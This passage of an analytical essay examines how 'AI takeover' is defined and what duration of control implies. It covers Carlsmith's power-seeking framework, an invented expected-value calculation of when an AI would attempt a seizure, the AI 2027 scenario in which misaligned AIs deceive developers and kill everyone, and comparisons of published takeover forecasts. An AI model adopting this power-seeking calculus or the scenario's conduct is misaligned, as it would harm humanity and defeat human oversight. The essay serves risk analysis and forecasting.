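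None of the three views matches the last column. On the act view, the first takeover might be a disaster that people recover and learn from. On the position view, an AI that killed everyone and then stopped working would not have taken over, although nobody would be left to try again. On the capacity view, the takeover has already happened when the critical try begins, even though people haven't failed yet.

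Whether a failure is final therefore depends on whether people can recover from what the AI does, however long it stays in control. If AIs usually handed control back after seizing it, as in the earlier example with made-up daily chances, people would probably get another try after a failed first one. But they couldn't plan on this, because the AI would decide whether they got it. And if the AI's first act were to release an incurable pathogen, it wouldn't matter whether it meant to hand control back the next day.

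It could also be too late to prevent a seizure but not too late to end one. A government that could not keep an AI out of its networks might still be able to cut the power to those networks a week later. Anyone who says it is "too late" should say which they mean, since people who can no longer prevent a seizure can still do a lot of useful work towards ending it.

### Processes that people won't stop

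A commenter on Carlsmith's analysis proposed defining the critical try without mentioning a DSA, as a choice to start some new process that people are unlikely to stop even if it goes badly, because they can't or won't. There must be a significant chance that the process goes badly, and the risk of catastrophe must rise greatly if it does. The commenter thought the most likely near-term failure was that AI progress would favour arrangements with less human control, and that AIs would gain a DSA only as a result.

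Another reader gave a similar example, in which people make the world economy depend on unaligned AIs and realise only five years later that they can't undo this. They failed their critical try when they created that dependence, although no AI could have seized control at the time.

This definition covers gradual disempowerment, which Carlsmith's mostly leaves out, and it explains why unwillingness to stop can be as dangerous as inability. It also makes the critical try harder to locate. AI spreads through the economy by many separate decisions, such as a company replacing its accountants, and each company could reverse its own, so the try, like the point of no return, may have no specific date.

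The wider definition suggests keeping it easy to stop relying on AI while a takeover can still be prevented. For example, a country that handed its power stations to AI could keep training enough engineers to run them by hand. That would cost money every year and look wasteful while the AI worked well, so a government would probably have to require it before the last experienced engineers retired.

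## How does the definition change arguments about AI risk?

According to many arguments about AI risk, an AI will try to take over because it can expect to gain more that way than by cooperating. How much it can expect to gain depends partly on how long it could stay in control, so someone who uses "takeover" for both an hour of control and a century of control may wrongly predict what the AI would choose.

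### When an AI would have reason to try

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith asks when it would be rational for an AI to try to take over the world. The AI has to be able to plan, act on its plans, and stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. It also has to consider taking over as an option. If someone asks you to get them coffee, you probably don't consider ruling the world first to make sure you can get it, and you would reject the idea at once if you did.

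The AI must also want some outcome in the world, and Carlsmith says it must care about what happens far enough ahead to both gain power and use that power for what it wants. If an AI has to fetch coffee within five minutes and can't take over the world in that time, taking over won't help it get the coffee. Carlsmith expects many takeover plans to require a fair amount of patience.

If an AI cares only about the near future, a slow takeover is useless to it, but a brief period of control is more satisfying. Suppose an AI needs 20 days to seize control and cares only about the next 30. It would have 10 days to use its power and no reason to mind losing it on day 31, so those 10 days would be worth as much to it as a million years of control. An AI that cared about the next thousand years could take much longer to seize control, but it would also need a much more secure position afterwards.

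Carlsmith considers the time horizon a weak point in the classic arguments, which often assume that an AI will care about the entire future. Companies will want AIs that can make money over the next year, say, but that only gives them a reason to build AIs that care about the next year. One reader replied that we wouldn't want a strict cutoff, since an AI might be able to make much more money in 13 months than in 12. This is a good reason to expect AIs to look somewhat beyond their deadlines, but not a thousand years beyond them.

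Even an AI that meets all these conditions might prefer to cooperate. Carlsmith lists five things that affect its choice:

- how much it values its best alternative to a takeover
- how much it would value the world after a successful takeover
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way
- how likely it is to succeed
- how much it dislikes failing

He adds that the AI has to want the kind of takeover it could get. You might enjoy being given a peaceful kingdom, but not want one you could take only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. The same applies to duration, since an AI that would love to rule forever might only be able to rule for a week, and might not want so short a takeover.

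### At least one paperclip

Bostrom describes an AI with the task of making at least one paperclip. As Carlsmith recalls the case, the AI takes over the world so that it can check again and again that the paperclip exists, and make some spares. Carlsmith finds the silliness instructive, because the AI's choice makes sense only if taking over has almost no downside for it. Even a 1% chance that people would shut it down and destroy its paperclip would make taking over much less attractive.

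Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI is 99.9% sure it has made a paperclip. If a takeover would remove all its doubt but had a 1% chance of ending with the paperclip destroyed, trying would lower its chance of reaching its goal to 99%, so it should not try. If the chance of failure were only 0.01%, trying would raise its chance of reaching its goal to 99.99%, so it should try to take over the world, even though the gain is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

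How long an AI would need to stay in control depends on its exact goal. For example, "make at least one paperclip" could mean that a paperclip must exist at some time or that one must always exist. In the first case, the AI needs control only until it has finished checking that the paperclip was made. In the second, it has to protect a paperclip from people, rust and rival AIs forever, so an hour of control would hardly help.

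Carlsmith also imagines a person who wants to make one paperclip and spend the next week with their family. If taking over the world would make the paperclip slightly more certain but require a month of hacking and construction work away from home, they would probably stay with their family. An AI might similarly have other motives that a takeover would frustrate. But if the takeover required only an afternoon, those motives would be a much weaker reason against it.

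### A worked example

The following numbers are also invented. An AI has a 0.6 chance of seizing control if it tries. If it seizes control, there is a 0.3 chance that its control will last. It values reaching its goal at 100, any failure at 0, and cooperating with people at 40.

If the AI can reach its goal as soon as it seizes control, the expected value of trying is

0.6 × 100 = 60

This is more than 40, so the AI should try. If the AI needs lasting control to reach its goal, the expected value of trying is

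0.6 × 0.3 × 100 = 18

This is less than 40, so the AI should cooperate. It has the same abilities and faces the same opposition in both cases. Someone who argued that it would attempt a takeover because it had a 60% chance of "taking over" would be right in the first case and wrong in the second.

The next table changes one number at a time.

| What changes | Value of trying if a seizure is enough | Value of trying if control must last | Value of cooperating |
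|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60: try | 18: cooperate | 40 |
| The chance of seizing control falls to 0.35 | 35: cooperate | 10.5: cooperate | 40 |
| The chance that control lasts rises to 0.8 | 60: try | 48: try | 40 |
| Cooperating is worth only 10 | 60: try | 18: try | 10 |
| Cooperating is worth 70 | 60: cooperate | 18: cooperate | 70 |
| Any failure is worth −50 | 40: no preference | −23: cooperate | 40 |

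If a seizure is enough, the AI should try whenever its chance of seizing control is above 0.4. If control must last, even a guaranteed seizure would be worth only 30, so trying would be worthwhile only if the AI became better at keeping control. With a 0.6 chance of seizing control, it should try only if its chance of then keeping it is above two thirds.

Many goals fall between these extremes, because an AI might get part of what it wants from a brief period of control. If control that doesn't last is worth *v*, the value of trying is

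0.6 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × *v*) = 18 + 0.42*v*

This exceeds 40 if *v* is more than about 52, so this AI should try if a brief seizure is worth at least slightly more than half as much to it as lasting control.

These results suggest that making control harder to seize gives both kinds of AI less reason to try, while making it harder to keep discourages only AIs that need to keep it. Training engineers to run power stations by hand, for example, would make control harder to keep, but an AI that wanted to release a pathogen or delete its own shutdown order might not care whether people regained the stations the following week.

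A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* expects AIs to place almost no value on cooperating, because their values would hardly overlap with ours. In that case, an AI would have reason to attempt a takeover even with a small chance of lasting control, and the distinction between seizing control and keeping it would matter much less to its decision. Barnett argues instead that a takeover could be easy and still not worth attempting, because the gains over compromise might be small. If an AI calculated that taking over would leave it one paperclip worse off, it wouldn't do it. They disagree about how much an AI could get by cooperating, which depends on its goals and on what people offer it.

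### When does the AI take over in AI 2027?

Stories about AI have to specify how long control lasts, often without giving a reason. A well-known example is AI 2027, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. Its readers included Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

In one of the scenario's two endings, a fictional company called OpenBrain has built an AI, Agent-4, whose goals differ from those its developers intended. A committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. By the end of 2027, Agent-5 is advising powerful officials. In 2028 it still needs permission for major decisions, but people almost always accept its recommendations. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs agree to replace themselves with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which has no rival.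 In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills everyone with a biological weapon, then keeps building factories and launches probes into space.

The chapter called "Takeover" covers 2030, which fits the act view, on which the takeover is the attack. On the capacity view, the AIs had taken over by 2029 at the latest, when everyone knew that they could overpower humanity if they turned on it. The position view might put the takeover in 2028 or 2029, depending on whether officials could still have got their way by rejecting the AI's advice. The AI Futures Project puts people's last plausible chance to control their own future in December 2027, which is closer to a point of no return. Two readers could therefore agree about everything that happens in the story and still date the takeover two years apart.

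The ending also assumes that the AI can keep control. The robots can run the economy before Consensus-1 attacks, so killing people doesn't cut off its electricity. It waits unusually long to make sure it succeeds. Its predecessor's goal is to protect Agent-4 indefinitely, and an hour of control would be of little use for that. In the worked example, this would be like setting the chance of keeping control close to 1. The story can't be evidence that an AI would keep control, because the group chose that outcome. Each of these details is reasonable in a story, though, and the group says that it explored many other branches and isn't particularly attached to this one.

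In the other ending, a committee of company leaders and government officials also takes over. They control a superintelligence loyal to them and use their power in a way that is largely good for the world. The scenario therefore uses "takeover" both for an AI killing everyone and for a few people gaining power over humanity's future without a massacre. How long the committee will rule, and whether its members might give up their power, could matter more to everyone else than how they gained it.

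In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios reports that its plan includes more openness from AI companies and spreading power across more companies and countries. An AI that seized control would then face more rivals, so its control would be less likely to last. That should discourage an AI that needs lasting control, like Agent-5, but it might do less to discourage one that needs control for only a week.

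### Would a human ruler be worse than an AI?

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking that a person taking over the world with AI's help would be worse than an AI taking over. Companies train AIs to be kind and honest, while evolution often rewarded selfishness in people. People who seize power are also likely to be worse than average, and some are vengeful or sadistic. An AI able to take over would probably be competent enough to avoid very costly mistakes. Davidson calls this a rough note and also gives reasons on the other side. For example, future AIs may get most of their training from automated tasks that reward using resources well but not being kind, and such AIs might create a future with little that people would value.

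Much of the comparison is about what each ruler would do over a very long time. If both lost power after a week, their plans for distant galaxies would matter far less than how many people they had killed to gain power and what they had done to keep it.

Davidson notes that people are often cruel because it helps them get what they want, so a dictator might behave better once his power was secure. If so, a short human takeover would include the worst of his rule and little of the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human ruler does 10 units of harm a year for five years and then 1 unit a year, while an AI does 2 units every year. After five years the human has done 50 units of harm and the AI 10. After 45 years each has done 90, and from then on the AI has done more, so which takeover is worse depends on how long they last. With different numbers, the AI could just as easily do less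 harm in the long run, which is closer to Davidson's own view. A fuller comparison would also include how likely each ruler is to die or give up power.

### What a takeover tells us about the AI

Davidson also thinks that if an AI took over, this would be strong evidence that its developers had failed to make it cooperative and willing to accept correction, but only moderate evidence that its other values were bad. An AI might want people to be happy and still be too willing to seize power for their sake.

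This inference depends on takeover being something that the AI chooses to do. As an illustration, suppose that 90% of very powerful AIs have good values and 10% have bad ones. Suppose also that 2% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones would seize control. Among the AIs that seize control, the share with bad values is then

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 62.5%

On the capacity view, all of these AIs have taken over, because all of them could seize control. Only 10% of them would have bad values, the same share as among powerful AIs in general. If we learned that an AI had taken over in this sense, we would know more about its abilities but nothing more about its values. Davidson's argument therefore works best on the act view, and it would be a mistake to apply it to an AI that people had freely put in charge.

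### Estimates of different events

People often compare probabilities of AI takeover as if everyone were forecasting the same event. Carlsmith gave a probability for each of his six premises, assuming in each case that the earlier ones were true:

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

Carlsmith's first four premises give about a 13.5% chance that power-seeking AI systems cause more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070. Adding the fifth gives about a 5.4% chance that they also permanently disempower nearly everyone. Carlsmith didn't estimate the chance of a seizure that people later reverse. But if every such seizure would meet the first four premises and cause that much damage, his 2021 figures imply that the chance of a seizure of any length is between 5.4% and 13.5%. This range is wide and rests on one person's estimates.

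Carlsmith says that his premises aren't precise enough for a prediction market and that people should treat his numbers as very tentative. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher, published several estimates in 2023 because he thought that people were confusing them. He gave a 22% chance of AI takeover, meaning that AI systems govern the world and neither share our values nor care a lot about helping us. This consists of 15% for AIs that people build and 7% for later AIs that those AIs build. He stressed that people need not die in a takeover, and gave only an 11% chance that most people die because of one. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within 10 years of building powerful AI, which he divided as follows:

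22% (takeover) + 9% (most people die for other reasons) + 15% (ruin in some other way) = 46%

By including the whole 22% in his 46%, Christiano treats every takeover as irreversible. He doesn't say that a takeover has to last, but his sum doesn't allow for an AI that governs the world for three months and then leaves. If that counts as a takeover, his takeover figure should be higher than the amount he counts toward the 46%. He presumably wasn't thinking of this case, and he warned that his numbers were rough and changed from day to day.

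Amadori and colleagues reproduce a list that gives a 50% chance of extinction, but none of Christiano's 2023 figures for deaths is close to that. His nearest figure of any kind is 46%, which includes futures in which everyone survives.

News reports can mix up these events too. Christiano said on a podcast that there was maybe a 10–20% chance of AI takeover with many or most humans dead. Al-Sibai's article quotes him accurately, but its headline, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, gives only the upper figure and calls the event an apocalypse. A reader who saw only the headline would probably think Christiano meant that everyone would die.

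Two similar numbers can also refer to different events. Christiano put the chance of takeover at 22%, and a commenter on his estimates put it at 24%. The commenter reached that number by asking whether AIs would take over the world before people solved alignment, and thought that alignment was 60% likely to come first. An AI that took over before then could count as a takeover in this forecast even if it later gave control back.

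### Deadlines and conditions

Forecasts also differ in what they assume. Christiano estimated a 50% chance that AIs built by humans would take over if nobody tried to prevent it. Another commenter put the chance of extinction, takeover or disempowerment above 95%, and Christiano at first contrasted this with his 50%. The commenter then explained that the 95% assumed that whatever precautions people took had not been enough. That assumption is much more pessimistic than Christiano's, under which the problem might still turn out to be easy.

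A deadline can be just as important. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave about a 12% chance of doom and at least a 9% chance of extinction by 2050. One reader worked out that extinction by 2050 must make up at least three quarters of Buterin's chance of doom, and compared this with Christiano, whose figures imply at most 20% / 46%, or about 43%. But Christiano's 20% is the chance that most people die within 10 years of powerful AI, which might not arrive until 2045. The reader noticed these differences and guessed that Christiano's comparable figure was below 30%, but it can't be calculated from what he published.

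A 2026 forecast shows how much a risk estimate can depend on its conditions. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of "total catastrophe" even if the world adopts Plan A, which would pause AI development in the mid-2030s. The plan's own estimate is a 5–20% chance that it or something like it will happen. Together, these figures put the chance of both Plan A and a catastrophe at about 0.75–3%. Kokotajlo's overall estimate of the risk would also have to include the chance of a catastrophe without Plan A. If a catastrophe were 50% likely without the plan, to invent a figure, and Plan A had a 10% chance of happening, the overall risk would be 46.5%.

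| Estimate | What has to happen | Must control last? | Deadline or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith: about 5% in 2021, over 10% in 2022 | AIs disempower nearly all humans, which is an existential catastrophe | Yes, permanently | By 2070 |
| Christiano: 22% | AIs that don't share our values or care much about us govern the world | He doesn't say, but he counts it as irreversible | Mostly within 10 years of powerful AI |
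| Christiano: 11% | Most people die because of a takeover | No | Within 10 years of powerful AI |
| Christiano: 46% | Humanity irreversibly ruins its future, with or without a takeover | No, but the ruin must | Within 10 years of powerful AI |
| Kokotajlo: about 15% | "Total catastrophe" | The phrase leaves this open | If something like Plan A happens |

Christiano's figures are the easiest to compare, since one person gave them at the same time. His takeover figure is also roughly comparable with Carlsmith's after an adjustment. Carlsmith's 5% includes a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build the relevant AI by 2070, while Christiano seems to assume that powerful AI will arrive. If we assume that the AI can be built by then, Carlsmith's 5.4% for permanent disempowerment rises to about 8% (5.4 / 0.65). If Carlsmith still gave that assumption a 65% chance in 2022, his revised estimate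 of over 10% rises to more than 15%. That is much closer to Christiano's 22% than the original 5% was, although Christiano and Carlsmith still define the event differently.

Kokotajlo's 15% isn't comparable with either of the other two figures. A total catastrophe might not involve a takeover, and his figure applies only to a world that has adopted a particular plan.

None of these estimates includes a test that an outsider could use to decide whether the event had happened. Carlsmith's comes closest, with a date and a dollar amount, but someone would still have to judge whether the disempowerment was permanent. Anyone who bet on a takeover might also have trouble collecting their winnings if one happened, which is a reason not to expect much from prediction markets on this subject.

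Forecasters should also say whether peaceful takeovers count. In the comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Barnett limited his argument to violent or unlawful takeovers, which he thinks are what most people mean. Kokotajlo replied with a hypothetical in which AIs invent an ideology so persuasive that people willingly starve to feed the robot economy. He then asked Barnett for his probability of a takeover by misaligned AIs within his lifetime, including gradual and peaceful ones. If the question hadn't mentioned those, Barnett could have given a low number while thinking a peaceful takeover was very likely.

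### What a scenario should specify

A scenario about AI takeover should specify who holds control, what they control, how long they keep it, whom their position is secure against, and whether they can give it up. The table lists these details for both endings of AI 2027 and for the earlier example of an AI that rules from March to June. Some entries are inferences because AI 2027 doesn't cover every detail directly.

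| | AI 2027, race ending | AI 2027, committee ending | The AI that leaves in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds control? | Consensus-1 | A small committee, through a loyal AI | One AI |
| Over what? | The Earth, then parts of space | Humanity's future, apart from resources promised to a Chinese AI | Armies, taxes and governments |
| For how long? | No end in sight | Not settled | Three months |
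| Secure against whom? | Everyone: people are dead and there is no rival AI | Probably the public, the law and other AIs | Everyone with a realistic chance of removing it |
| Can the holder give it up? | Not to people, since none are left | Probably, if the members agree | Yes, and it does |

What we should do about a scenario can depend on who, if anyone, could end the ruler's control. If people can't remove an AI from power but other AIs could, a rival AI might be able to help, though it might then take control itself. If a committee rules through an AI that would obey any successor the members chose, persuading the members to hold elections could end their rule. Persuading them would be pointless if they had already ordered the AI never to obey anyone else.

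A forecast needs the same details in a form that other people can check. For example, it might say, "By the end of 2045, AI systems will have overruled the world's major governments on military and economic policy for at least 30 days in a row, and no government will have been able to stop them during that time." This would include a takeover in which the AIs hand back control after three months, but not a one-hour seizure. It would also leave out Barnett's peaceful AIs if governments never opposed them, so a forecaster who wanted to include those would need a second question about who made the decisions. Forecasters could then repeat the original question with a year or ten years in place of 30 days. The gaps between their answers would show how much of the risk they expected to come from takeovers that end.
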